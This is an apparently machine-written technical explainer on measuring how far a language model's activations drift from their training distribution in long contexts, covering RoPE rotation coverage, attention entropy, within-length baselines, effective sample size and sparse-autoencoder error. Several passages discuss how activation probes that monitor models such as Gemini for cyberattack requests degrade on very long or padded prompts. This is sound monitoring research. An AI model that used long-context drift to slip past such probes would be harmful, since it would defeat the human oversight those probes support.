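# Measuring how far a language model's activations leave their training distribution in long contexts

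## What it means for a long-context activation to be out of distribution

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. For every token it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises them layer by layer until the last layer predicts the next token. Researchers study activations to work out what a model computes, and companies have begun to monitor them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes, small classifiers that read the activations of Google's Gemini and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Every such tool is built from activations collected on text of a certain length. On much longer text the activations may look different, and the tool or the model itself may then stop working.

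A set of activations is out of distribution when it follows a different probability distribution from the reference activations. Strictly, a single vector can't be out of distribution in this sense, but it can be improbable under the reference distribution.

### How length gets into a hidden state

Nearly all current language models are transformers. At each layer, a transformer holds one vector per token, called the token's hidden state. Each layer adds its output to this vector, and the running sum is called the residual stream. A layer usually adds the output of a small feed-forward network, which processes each token separately, and the output of attention, which moves information between tokens. So context length can change a hidden state only through attention.

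Attention runs in several parallel heads. A head multiplies each hidden state by three learned matrices, which gives every token a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. For token $i$, the head takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token $j$ up to and including $i$, and scales the result to get a score $s_{ij}$. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

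$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}$$

The head's output for token $i$ is the average of the value vectors under these weights.

These scores take no account yet of how far apart two tokens are. Most current models supply the distance with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which splits queries and keys into pairs of coordinates and rotates pair $n$ of a token at position $p$ by the angle $p\omega_n$. After the rotation the score depends on the content of the two tokens and on their distance $m$, and not on where in the text they stand, as Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *LM-Infinite*, set out. It is a sum with one term per pair, and each term rises and falls like a cosine as the distance grows:

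$$s(m) = \sum_n |z_n| \cos(m\omega_n + \phi_n)$$

The content of the two tokens determines the sizes $|z_n|$ and the phases $\phi_n$. The speeds $\omega_n$ vary widely. In *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, Wu, Du and Peng (2026) calculate that with the settings of Meta's Llama 3, the fastest pair completes more than 5,215 turns over 32,768 tokens, while the slowest completes about a hundredth of one. The slowest pair would need roughly two and a half million tokens to complete a full turn. A fast pair, on its own, goes through all its angles within a few tokens, but longer text takes the slow pairs to angles that never arose in training.

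A token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the token at position 3,000 has the same hidden state whether the document stops at 4,000 tokens or runs to 400,000. The exception is any position method that changes the rotation speeds with the length of the input. A long-context activation is the activation of a token with many tokens before it, so the activations early in a long document are not long-context activations.

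Length affects tokens late in a long context in two ways. First, some query-key pairs are further apart than any pair was in training. Second, the attention weights sum to one however many tokens share them, so a relevant token has to outscore more competitors. To hold half the total weight against $n-1$ tokens with equal scores, its score must exceed theirs by $\ln(n-1)$, which is about 8.3 at 4,096 tokens and 11.8 at 131,072. Han and colleagues derived limiting results for both effects and found both in the attention scores and attention entropy of Llama-2. They also plotted hidden states from an early layer of that model and saw that roughly the first 25 tokens of a text occupy regions of their own, far from all later tokens. This gap distorts any comparison that carelessly mixes early and late positions, though length does not cause it.

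When the attention weights change, so does the weighted average of value vectors that the layer adds to the residual stream. The next layer computes its queries, keys and values from the result. We can't tell from the equations whether the deviation then grows or shrinks over dozens of layers, so it has to be measured.

### Three situations that look alike

According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developers of this current open model trained its Flash version on 32 trillion tokens and its Pro version on 33 trillion. For both, they increased the sequence length from 4K tokens (about 4,000) to 16K, 64K and finally 1M, so the trained context length, the longest sequence used in training, is a million tokens. At 64K they also introduced sparse attention, in which a token attends to only a selection of the earlier ones, and this should relieve some of the crowding.

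Text that runs past the trained length is the clearest case of leaving the training distribution. *TuringLLM* (2026) describes a model trained at 4K, then 32K, then 128K, and labels its results at 256K and 512K as extrapolation without training. At those lengths, some distances between tokens are certainly new to the model. The effect varies a great deal with the position method. In Han and colleagues' tests on academic papers, an unadjusted Llama-2, trained on 4K segments, went from a perplexity of 3.8 at 4K to about 8,500 at 8K. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

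A text can also stay inside the trained length and still reach distances that training rarely covered. An, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, count how often each distance $i$ occurs in a training corpus $C$ of sequences $s$ with lengths $|s|$:

$$f(i) = \sum_{s \in C} \max(|s| - i,\, 0)$$

A sequence of 2,048 tokens contains 2,047 neighbouring pairs but only one pair at distance 2,047. Even if every training sequence were full, only a quarter of all pairs would be 1,024 or more tokens apart, and about 6 per cent would be 1,536 or more apart. Real documents are often shorter than the window, which lowers these shares. An and colleagues found them to be under 20 and under 5 per cent respectively in SlimPajama, a widely used training corpus.

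To test whether the rarity of a distance matters, An and colleagues trained two models of 1.3 billion parameters, one on 2K-token sequences and one on 4K, and tracked the longest text in which each could still retrieve at least two of four hidden numbers. Both models reached 1,280 tokens once that distance had appeared about 100 billion times in their training. This is decent evidence that frequency matters more than the maximum training length. But they measured retrieval and did not compare hidden states, so it remains an inference that rare distances lead to unusual activations.

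Under current training schedules, long contexts can easily be rare in the training data. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes pre-training on 7.1 trillion tokens, then extending the context from 4K to 64K with about 194 billion, around 3 per cent as many. Naturally long documents are also scarce. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes extension phases at 32K, 65K, 131K and 262K, and in the first three the supply of naturally long image documents fell short of the budget.

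In the remaining case, the context is well within the model's range but outside the readout's. A readout is any tool that turns activations into a statement about the model, and developers commonly build readouts on short text because it takes little compute. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rebuild each activation from a few active features out of a large learned dictionary, are one example. For *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), OpenAI researchers used contexts of 64 tokens in all their experiments, including those on GPT-4. For *Llama Scope* (2024), He, Shu and colleagues cut each document to 1,024 tokens, although Llama 3.1 accepts 128K. Kramár and colleagues deliberately left long prompts out of most of their probe training, then tested on long prompts, of which the benign ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Existing probe designs generalised poorly, although Gemini's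 developers had built the model for such lengths.

The cases overlap in practice. The 100,000th token of a document is far beyond the data a Llama Scope SAE was trained on, and it is also in a range where the model itself had little training. If the SAE reconstructs the activation badly, the document's length alone is not enough to determine which of the two is the cause.

### What stands in for the training distribution

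Nobody stores the activations a model produces during training, so their distribution can't be looked up. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so at two bytes per number, the hidden states for one trillion training tokens would take up about 260 petabytes. They would also be the wrong activations, because the weights changed at every training step and most of them would come from earlier versions of the model.

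Researchers want the distribution of activations that the finished weights would produce on the training text. For most open models, outsiders do not have that text, so they run the finished model on ordinary text of in-range length and use the resulting activations as a stand-in. He and colleagues did this with SlimPajama, keeping its proportions of web pages, code, books and papers. A developer can get closer. The Qwen team trained the SAEs for *Qwen-Scope* (2026) on text sampled from its own pre-training data. The activations still came from the final weights, which for one of the seven models were the weights after instruction training, a later stage that teaches a model to follow requests.

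Each stand-in also depends on which tokens are counted. He et al. excluded the markers for the start and end of a text. The Qwen team filtered out activations of extreme magnitude, which in two of its models occurred mostly at the first token. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that such exclusions can greatly change the measured reconstruction error. Delisle and Tan ran one of the Qwen-Scope SAEs on short passages of Wikipedia text and computed the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the squared reconstruction error divided by the total variance. Over all tokens it was 1.02, slightly worse than guessing the mean activation every time, but it fell to 0.24 when they dropped the 0.8 per cent of activations with the largest magnitudes. So a few tokens lay outside the SAE's reference distribution even in short, ordinary text.

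The right reference activations depend on whether the question is about the SAE's training distribution or the language model's. Activations from 1,024-token documents are a fair reference for testing whether new activations fall outside a Llama Scope SAE's training distribution, but a poor one for Llama 3.1's, because no token in those documents has more than about a thousand tokens before it.

### A shift, a large shift and a harmful one

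Any difference between two distributions counts as a distribution shift, and activations from different positions almost certainly differ in distribution. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports the reconstruction loss of SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 9B by token position. For the residual stream, the loss starts near zero, rises quickly over the first few tokens, and keeps rising before it gradually levels off. Because the SAE is a fixed function, its average error can differ between two positions only if the activations there are distributed differently. These differences appear even at ordinary context lengths. With enough samples, a sensitive test will find a shift almost anywhere, so merely detecting one is of little value.

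Judging whether a shift is large requires a unit of measurement and a baseline for comparison. Activations from two samples of equal length also differ somewhat by chance and by topic, so the distance between short and long contexts has to be clearly larger than those differences.

Whether a shift in an activation causes harm is a separate question, because it depends on how the activation is used. A linear probe, for example, scores a hidden state $h$ by its dot product $w \cdot h$ with a learned direction $w$. If long context moves the hidden state by $\delta$, the score changes by $w \cdot \delta$. A small displacement along $w$ can therefore push the score over the decision threshold, even though a much larger one at right angles to $w$ would leave it unchanged. Measuring only the total distance, without its direction, can't distinguish these cases.

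An SAE's measured error can rise sharply with context length even when its reconstruction seems to have got little worse. Delisle and Tan evaluated a released SAE for the small model Pythia-160M at several context lengths, and its fraction of variance unexplained rose from 0.024 at 128 tokens to 0.119 at 2,049. It rose because the first principal component, which the SAE reconstructs almost perfectly, fell from 88 to 33 per cent of the activations' variance. Outside that component, the unexplained fraction fell slightly, from 0.194 to 0.178. The longest contexts were made of texts joined with separators, so more than length changed, and 2,049 tokens is short by present standards.

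A probe can fail on shifted activations even when the model itself still works. *Latent Undertow* (2026) provides evidence of this from typing errors, a different kind of shift. A typo sharply rotates the hidden state at the affected token, and the disturbance fades within a handful of tokens. Probes that read only that position break, while the model's output stays fluent. Long contexts could well break probes while leaving the output fluent too, but there is no reason to expect their effects to fade after a few tokens.

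Long contexts can also cause harm without shifting the hidden states. A probe that averages its score over every token will miss ten revealing tokens among 900,000 harmless ones, even if each hidden state looks just as it would in a short prompt. Wu and colleagues derive a related limit for the model's own attention. Under stated conditions, beyond some context length, a single head's fixed preference for one key over another either reverses at too many distances or no longer distinguishes adjacent positions. Their argument depends on rotation speeds and the size of the window, not on the lengths used in training.

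A model's failure rate and its activations' measured distance from the training distribution can both rise with the token count even if they are otherwise barely related. A shift measure is therefore informative only if it predicts failure better than a length-only predictor, which uses only the token count.

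## Choosing the reference sample and the within-length baseline

To measure a shift, a researcher picks a layer and a range of token positions, collects activations there from texts of ordinary length and a second set from long texts, and computes a distance between the two sets. The researcher then compares this distance with the distances between independent samples of texts of the same length, and works out whether any excess comes from the length of the long texts or from something else about them.

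### From two sets of activations to one number

When the question is about a probe or an SAE, the distance should be measured at the layer the tool reads. For questions about the model itself, it makes sense to measure several layers and give each its own baseline, because the scale of the activations changes with depth. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, found that the average size of a hidden state grows more than a hundredfold across the layers of GPT-2, so a distance that would be enormous near the input can be trivial near the output.

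Activations for the opening tokens of a text occupy different regions from those for later tokens, so the reference positions should start well after the opening. A study might compare positions 2,000 to 4,000 of ordinary documents with positions 100,000 to 102,000 of long ones. Both samples need the same number of documents and tokens per document, and the same rules for excluding special tokens and extreme activations.

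Call the reference sample $R$, the long-context sample $L$ and the distance between them $D(R, L)$. For the within-length baseline, the researcher takes a larger pool of ordinary documents, draws two disjoint sets from it, each as large as $R$, and computes the distance between those. Repeating this with fresh draws gives a mean $\bar D_0$ and a standard deviation $s_0$, and the standardised distance is

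$$z = \frac{D(R, L) - \bar D_0}{s_0}$$

If the baseline distances average 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.05, an observed distance of 0.60 gives $z = 4$.

The sample sizes have to match because chance differences between samples usually push the estimated distance above zero, and smaller samples tend to push it further. This bias is particularly bad for Mahalanobis distance, as a later section explains. As the samples grow, the baseline distances shrink and become less variable, so $z$ keeps rising even if the shift stays the same size. So $z$ measures how clearly a study detected a shift, and the study should report the raw distance alongside it.

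Long texts may also vary more among themselves than short ones do, so both lengths need a baseline. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, divided the distance between two groups by the larger of the two within-group baselines. They compared recorded runs of software agents and robots, each reduced to a dozen or so numbers, so only their method carries over to activations. They counted two groups as separate if the ratio was at least 3 and the distance was stable across random draws. Of 52 pairs, 33 met both criteria, but only 9 of the 21 pairs of robot demonstrations did, because demonstrations of a single skill already differed a lot.

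A cut-off like 3 is a convention, and harm can occur below it. When Zhang and colleagues moved the model Qwen3-8B from one agent program to another, the distance between its runs was 3.81, against baselines of 1.48 and 1.74. That is only 2.19 times the larger baseline, yet the share of software issues the model resolved rose from 1.7 to 6.4 per cent. The ratio came from samples of 150 runs, and samples that small raise the baseline, which lowers the ratio.

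The baseline and the distances between groups also depend on the number of coordinates. When Zhang and colleagues described search traces with 34 numbers instead of 12, the baseline for one group rose from 0.19 to 0.44 and its distance from another group rose from 2.97 to 5.65. But the average baseline stayed at about 13 per cent of the average distance between groups. Hidden states have thousands of coordinates, and the number varies between models, so raw distances from two models are not comparable.

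### Separating length from what comes with it

Texts of 100,000 tokens are mostly books, transcripts and code, while texts of 2,000 tokens are mostly web pages. A plain comparison of the two is therefore partly a comparison of genres. To avoid this, a researcher can place the same final passage after prefixes of different lengths and record the hidden state $h_i$ at the last token of passage $i$ each time. The displacement

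$$\delta_i = h_i^{\text{long}} - h_i^{\text{short}}$$

then compares a token with itself. The wording of the passage cannot explain the difference, though the content of the prefix still can.

A crossed design controls for the prefix by testing each passage with every combination of length and prefix type. Changing the position indices, which RoPE uses to set its rotation angles, allows further comparisons.

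| Comparison | What changes for the final passage |
|---|---|
| All position indices raised by a constant | Nothing under RoPE, apart from rounding |
| Passage's indices raised, prefix's left alone | Distance to the prefix |
| Long filler against short filler | Distances and the number of competing tokens |
| Long natural text against short natural text | Distances, number of tokens and content |
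| Natural text against filler of equal length | Content |

Adding the same number to every position index leaves the distances between tokens unchanged, so under RoPE it checks the software rather than testing the effect of length. Zhang and colleagues ran this check on 33 public models. Of these, 21 use RoPE or ALiBi, which lowers each attention score in proportion to distance. In 32-bit arithmetic, 40 of those models' 948,000 answers changed. The other twelve models add a learned vector for each absolute position, and their accuracy fell by 0.13 to 0.52 when all the indices shifted by 256.

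Many models run in 16-bit arithmetic, where the check can fail even with RoPE. In *When Precision Meets Position*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) shifted the position indices of Llama-2-7B in 16-bit BFloat16 and found that its attention weights changed, chiefly those on the first token. The effect disappeared in 32-bit arithmetic. The error in the first token's attention scores grew with sequence length, so rounding error could be mistaken for an effect of context length. Researchers studying hidden states can guard against this by repeating part of the measurement in 32-bit arithmetic.

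Raising only the passage's indices creates a gap that puts it farther from the prefix without adding a token. Zhang and colleagues found that gaps changed the answers under all three position methods, and a gap of only 64 positions changed accuracy by up to 0.44. But ordinary text has no such gaps, since a real long document has tokens at every distance in between.

That objection is relevant to the claim that length itself hurts performance. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that performance fell by 13.9 to 85 per cent as inputs grew, and that it still fell when all the irrelevant tokens were masked from attention. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) tried the same masking on a task that requires retrieving a number from the context. With 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, masking the filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy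 by 46 points, while leaving it visible did not reduce accuracy. Liu attributes the loss to the long gaps that masking leaves between positions. This explanation is persuasive for retrieval, but Liu's replication on exam questions did not test visible filler at the longest lengths, so the effect of length on that task remains open.

The kind of filler matters just as much. In Liu's retrieval task, the same model's accuracy stayed between 0.96 and 1.00 at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens when the filler was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. Accuracy fell to between 0.11 and 0.21 when the filler was statements in the same format as the one the model had to find, some of which gave a rival answer. Whitespace can also lower accuracy. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the model scored 59.1 per cent without filler, 57.5 per cent with 4,096 tokens of neutral text and 36.0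 per cent with the same amount of whitespace. A study that uses one kind of padding may measure how unusual that padding is, so using two or three kinds is safer.

Liu measured answers and attention, while Huber, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared hidden states directly in *Short Data, Long Context*. They repeated one block of 2,048 tokens 64 times to fill a context of about 131,000 tokens, then compared the hidden states at the same place in each copy. These hidden states grew less alike with each layer, and their similarity rose and fell irregularly with position. They attribute the differences solely to RoPE.

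The experiment does not establish that explanation. They describe the copies as separate segments that do not attend to one another. If so, RoPE would give every copy the same hidden states in exact arithmetic, so the differences must have another source, such as rounding. If later copies could attend to earlier ones, the number of visible tokens grew along with the position, so the experiment did not isolate position. The growth from layer to layer is still useful to know because it means that a small effect near the input can become a large one in later layers.

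### What padding does to hidden states

Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, show how easily padding can produce a shift that looks meaningful. They studied ways to adapt Gemma 2 2B-IT, a small open model from Google, to label online comments as toxic, obscene, threatening and so on, without changing the model's weights. One method, GEPA, rewrites the instruction text. Prompt tuning adds learned vectors to the input, and prefix tuning gives every attention layer learned keys and values. As a placebo, they also ran the model with a prompt lengthened with padding.

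For 1,000 fixed examples, they recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and subtracted the hidden state that the original prompt had produced for the same example. They then measured how much of this displacement was common to all examples. At layer 6 of 26, the average displacement accounted for 96 to 98 per cent of the squared displacement under the three adaptations and 95 per cent under padding. At layer 18, it accounted for 57 to 68 per cent under the adaptations and 48 per cent under padding.

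After the average was removed, the effective rank of what remained, which is roughly the number of directions over which the variation spreads, could not exceed 999 with 1,000 examples. At layer 18 it was between 476 and 573 for the adaptations and 500 for padding, which served as the placebo. Effective rank therefore did not distinguish the adaptations from padding, although the adaptations improved the model's labels and padding made them worse.

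Distance did no better at ranking the conditions. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way. At layer 18, the states' average similarity to the originals was 0.961 under padding, 0.902 under GEPA and 0.497 under prefix tuning. So padding moved the states least and hurt performance, while prefix tuning moved them most and gave the best results.

Aleksandrov and colleagues also trained probes to read the correct labels from the original states. The probes scored between 0.77 and 0.83 on those states, but between 0.16 and 0.73 on states from the adapted prompts. Padding degraded them similarly. New probes trained on the adapted states scored between 0.74 and 0.80, so the information was still present and only its position in the activation space had changed.

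These results come from one small model and from prompts far shorter than a long context (the optimised GEPA instruction had about 1,850 tokens), so they don't establish how large the effect of padding is at 100,000 tokens. The same control can still be used at that length. Aleksandrov and colleagues treated the padding effect as something to subtract, but in a long-context study it is part of what the researcher wants to know. The displacement under long neutral filler estimates the effect of length, and any additional displacement under natural text of the same length is the effect of content.

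### Splitting a hidden state into position and context

A researcher who already has activations from many documents can separate some of these influences by averaging. Song and Zhong write the hidden state at position $t$ of document $c$ as a sum of four vectors:

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t}$$

With $C$ documents of $T$ tokens each, the definitions are

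$$\mu = \frac{1}{CT}\sum_{c,t} h_{c,t}, \qquad \mathrm{pos}_t = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c} h_{c,t} - \mu, \qquad \mathrm{ctx}_c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} h_{c,t} - \mu$$

The global mean $\mu$ is common to every token. The position part $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is the average deviation of all tokens at position $t$, and the context part $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is the average deviation of all tokens in document $c$. The residual is whatever remains after subtracting the other three. Statisticians know this as a two-way analysis of variance, with position and document as the two factors. Because the deviations cancel when summed over positions or over documents, the average squared lengths add up exactly:

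$$\overline{\|h_{c,t}-\mu\|^2} = \overline{\|\mathrm{pos}_t\|^2} + \overline{\|\mathrm{ctx}_c\|^2} + \overline{\|\mathrm{resid}_{c,t}\|^2}$$

This gives the share of all variation that goes with position alone.

Song and Zhong estimated the parts from 6,400 samples of text per model. In GPT-2, which learns a vector for each absolute position, the norm of the position part was 0.84 times that of the centred hidden states on web text. In Llama 2, which uses RoPE, the ratio was 0.14 on web text, 0.07 on Wikipedia articles and 0.21 on code. The position vectors lay close to a subspace of only about nine to twelve dimensions in most of the models, and they traced a smooth curve as $t$ increased. Song and Zhong worked within ordinary context lengths, so finding out where the curve goes beyond them requires new measurements. A later section describes experiments that test whether altering such position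 vectors changes the model's behaviour.

The decomposition needs every document to reach every position, which is a problem for long contexts because a document of 4,000 tokens contributes nothing at position 100,000. If a researcher averages over whatever documents are available, $\mathrm{pos}_t$ at large $t$ includes only long documents, such as books and code, and a difference in genre looks like an effect of position. Researchers can avoid this by using only documents that cover the full range, or by placing the same passages after prefixes of several lengths.

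The other weakness is that $\mathrm{pos}_t$ captures only the average effect of length across documents. If a long context moves the hidden states of code in one direction and those of novels in the opposite direction, the two movements cancel in $\mathrm{pos}_t$ and end up in the residual. Length can therefore have a large effect on individual documents even when the position part is small.

### Why a document is not a thousand observations

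Hidden states from the same document share a context part, so they resemble one another more than hidden states from different documents do. A thousand tokens from one novel therefore provide less information about hidden states in general than one token from each of a thousand books. A baseline that treats tokens from the same document as independent will be too small.

The usual correction starts from the intra-class correlation $\rho$. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the proportion of the total variance that lies between groups, here between documents. Take $m$ tokens from one document and a single number for each, with variance $\sigma^2$. The sum of these numbers has variance $m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2$, which is $1+(m-1)\rho$ times as large as it would be for independent tokens. For $n$ tokens in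 documents of $m$ tokens each, the effective sample size is therefore

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With 100 documents of 1,000 tokens and a correlation of 0.05, the denominator is 50.95, so the 100,000 tokens carry as much information as about 1,960 independent ones. Taking more tokens from each document barely helps, because the equivalent number of independent tokens cannot exceed $100/0.05 = 2{,}000$. The same 100,000 tokens are equivalent to about 3,850 independent ones if they come from 200 documents of 500 tokens, but only about 20 if they come from a single document.

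Documents of unequal length reduce the effective sample size further. For these, *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) replaces $m$ with $\sum m_j^2 / \sum m_j$, an average length that gives long documents more weight. For example, 99 documents of 1,000 tokens are equivalent to about 1,940 independent tokens. If we add one document of 100,000 tokens, count every token equally and keep the correlation at 0.05 throughout, the effective sample size drops to about 78, because half of all the tokens now come from one source. This is a good reason to take the same number of tokens from every document.

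The value 0.05 is only an illustration. No single value will hold for a whole hidden state, because each coordinate has its own correlation, and so does each statistic computed from it. Noonan gives an example of estimating the cut-off below which a given share of scores will fall, using about 1,000 observations drawn as whole documents. The data were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for a cut-off at the median, and about 621 at the 95th percentile. In another dataset, of questions grouped by paragraph, scores within a paragraph were almost uncorrelated, but whether they exceeded the 90th percentile was correlated. Anyone who sets an alarm threshold on a shift measure should estimate the correlation at that threshold.

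A researcher can avoid choosing a value for $\rho$ by keeping documents whole. In the within-length baseline, the two samples must come from different documents. If the tokens of each document are instead split at random between the samples, the samples will look almost identical, and any long text will seem far away by comparison. Permutation tests, which a later section explains for kernel distances, repeatedly shuffle the labels "short" and "long" to see what distances arise by chance. They must also shuffle labels by whole document. If the same passage appears after both a short and a long prefix, the shuffle should swap the two labels within that pair, for all of the passage's tokens at once.

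*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a similar correction for language models' average scores on tests with grouped questions. Its clustered standard error adds up the products of deviations within each group. The correction therefore ranges from none, when answers within a group are unrelated, to treating each group as a single observation, when they are perfectly correlated. This matters when testing whether a shift measure predicts failures, because a model's failures on questions about the same long document tend to occur together.

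### Predicting failure better than the token count

A shift measure can appear to predict failure without improving on the token count, so the length-only predictor serves as a second baseline. Suppose a model fails on 10 of 100 questions at 4,000 tokens and on 50 of 100 at 64,000, and a shift measure has one value for every short text and a higher value for every long one. If one failed and one successful question are drawn at random, the measure is higher for the failed question 74 per cent of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Yet the measure contains no information beyond length. Among the 64,000-token questions alone, every pair is tied, so the figure is 50 per cent.

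A fair test can take either of two forms. A researcher can hold the length fixed and ask whether the texts with larger shifts fail more often. Or the researcher can combine several lengths in one model, where $d_i$ is the shift of text $i$ and $\alpha_{L_i}$ is a separate constant for each length:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{fail}_i)}{1-P(\text{fail}_i)} = \alpha_{L_i} + \gamma d_i$$

The measure is useful if including $\gamma d_i$ improves predictions for documents not used to fit the model. Both forms need a value of $d_i$ for each document. A distance between two whole samples provides only one number per length, so it cannot be tested this way.

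Length alone can predict a model's success almost as well as more detailed measures. Zhang and colleagues trained two models on a number puzzle and predicted whether each would solve a given problem. Twelve statistics of the model's search, such as its depth and how often it backtracked, gave a pseudo-$R^2$ (a measure of fit, where higher is better) of 0.48 to 0.51. Token count alone gave 0.44 to 0.46.

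Liu's retrieval experiments had the opposite outcome. For each of 126,473 trials on five models, Liu recorded the share of attention that eight selected heads gave to the statement containing the answer. Liu measured loss as the fall in the log-probability of the correct answer compared with a short prompt. The logarithm of the attention share explained between 35 and 58 per cent of the variance in the loss, and the logarithm of the length explained between 2 and 8 per cent. The main comparison only covered lengths from 512 to 2,048 tokens, too narrow a range for length to matter much. But Liu repeated it on two models between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, where the attention share explained about a third of the variance and length explained 2 or 3 per cent.

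Attention also predicted the loss better when Liu compared only trials with the same length and the same answer position, so it passes the fixed-length test. Its use as a warning signal is limited, because computing it requires knowing where the answer is, and it comes from the same run of the model as the failure it predicts. Most of its success also came from contexts that contained a rival answer. In contexts without one, where losses were small, it explained only 2 to 10 per cent of the variance.

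## Shift in attention weights and attention outputs

Most measures of attention don't require knowing where the answer is, unlike the share that Liu recorded. Researchers can apply them to each step of a head's computation: the rotation angles, the scores, the weights after the softmax, and the weighted average of value vectors that the head outputs.

### Which rotation angles training covered

RoPE fixes the angles in advance, so checking them requires no data. A head of Llama-2 has 128 coordinates, or 64 pairs. Pair $n$, counting from zero, turns by $\omega_n = 10{,}000^{-n/64}$ radians per token of distance, where 10,000 is called the base. A pair completes a full turn within $L$ tokens if $L\omega_n \ge 2\pi$. At Llama-2's training length of 4,096 tokens, 46 of the 64 pairs complete a full turn. The other 18 turn through only part of a circle, and the slowest turns through about 7.5 per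 cent of it. At 8,192 tokens the slowest pair reaches 15 per cent, so half of its range is new. At 32,768 tokens it reaches 60 per cent, and training covered an eighth of that range.

Training on longer text does not by itself ensure that every pair completes a full turn, because developers usually also raise the base, which slows the rotation. With Llama 3's base of 500,000 and a length of 131,072 tokens, 49 pairs complete a turn, and the slowest pair covers about 5 per cent of one.

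Wu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models from a Distributional Perspective*, turned coverage into a number for each pair. They divided the circle into 360 equal intervals and computed $F_k(L)$, the share of positions from 0 to $L-1$ whose angle falls in interval $k$. The disturbance of a pair when the length grows from $L$ to $L'$ is

$$D = \sum_{k} F_k(L') \ln \frac{F_k(L') + \epsilon}{F_k(L) + \epsilon}$$

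Averaging $D$ over all pairs gives one value for the model. Angles that are common at the longer length but absent from training raise this value a lot, by an amount that depends on $\epsilon$, a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For Llama-2's slowest pair, going from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens gives a disturbance of about 4.6 if $\epsilon$ is $10^{-6}$ and about 9.2 if it is $10^{-10}$. Values from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same $\epsilon$.

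The formula also counts every position once. An and colleagues counted distances and found that short ones are far more frequent than long ones in training, so weighting each distance by its frequency would describe the training distribution better.

Wu, Gu and colleagues used the measure to choose between ways of stretching Llama-2's context. Position interpolation divides every rotation speed by the stretching factor, which keeps slow pairs within their trained range but puts some faster ones at angles between those seen in training. YaRN, a popular refinement, slows only the slow pairs. For each pair, Wu, Gu and colleagues chose whichever treatment disturbed it less. At 8K tokens the average disturbance was 0.024 under interpolation, 0.026 under YaRN and 0.007 under their method. After fine-tuning at the new length, the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 scored 30.7, 30.5 and 31.2 respectively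 on LongBench-E, a set of long-document tasks. Compared with interpolation, their method reduced disturbance by 72 per cent and raised the score by about half a point.

They then raised the disturbance on purpose, and the average score fell from 31.15 to 30.71. The drop is small, but fine-tuning had let each model adapt to its new angles, so an unadapted model's score would probably fall more. Across lengths, the relation reversed. When they stretched the 7-billion-parameter model to 16K instead of 8K, the disturbance under their method rose from 0.007 to 0.023, and the score improved from 27.8 to 30.1. The measure is useful for comparing methods at one length, but these results don't support using it to predict scores across lengths.

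Full coverage of the rotation angles in training is not enough for good performance either. With a base of about 700, all 64 pairs would complete a full turn within 4,096 tokens, so longer texts would introduce hardly any new angles. But *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) reports that a model with an unsuitable base can keep its perplexity low on long text and still lose the ability to retrieve information from it. The paper's proposed explanation is that a head's tendency to favour similar tokens over random ones weakens with distance, which sets a minimum base for each context length.

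*Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* accepts that long inputs rotate some coordinates beyond their trained range, but argues that this alone doesn't explain the failure. In trained heads, the keys and queries form two tight, separate clusters. This separation lets a head put attention weight on a "sink" token, which absorbs attention when the head has nothing to pass on, but longer inputs damage the separation. If this account is right, new angles do harm by changing the attention scores, so it makes sense to measure the scores directly.

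### Logits, entropy and the number of tokens

Researchers often call the score $s_{ij}$ a logit. The maximum attention logit of token $i$ is the largest of its scores, $\max_j s_{ij}$. It is cheap to compute, and it shows when a head starts producing values it never produced in training. On its own it says little about the attention weights, because adding the same constant to all of a token's scores raises the maximum and leaves every weight unchanged. The logarithm of the largest weight does not have this problem:

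$$\ln \max_j a_{ij} = \max_j s_{ij} - \ln \sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}$$

The maximum also tends to grow simply because a longer context contains more tokens. If the scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected gap between the highest and lowest of $n$ scores is roughly $2\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) uses this result in designing an attention mechanism. The gap is about $8.2\sigma$ for 4,096 tokens and $9.1\sigma$ for 32,768, so a rise of about 12 per cent between those lengths is not evidence that the distribution of scores has changed.

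Attention entropy measures how widely a token spreads its attention:

$$H_i = -\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} \ln a_{ij}$$

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. If a head attends equally to $k$ tokens and ignores the rest, its entropy $H$ is $\ln k$, so $e^{H}$ can be read as the effective number of tokens attended to. The maximum entropy is $\ln n$, which occurs when the head attends equally to all $n$ tokens. This maximum is 8.32 nats at 4,096 tokens and 10.40 at 32,768, so the entropy of a head that always attends equally to all tokens rises by 2.08 nats between these lengths even though its behavior hasn't changed.

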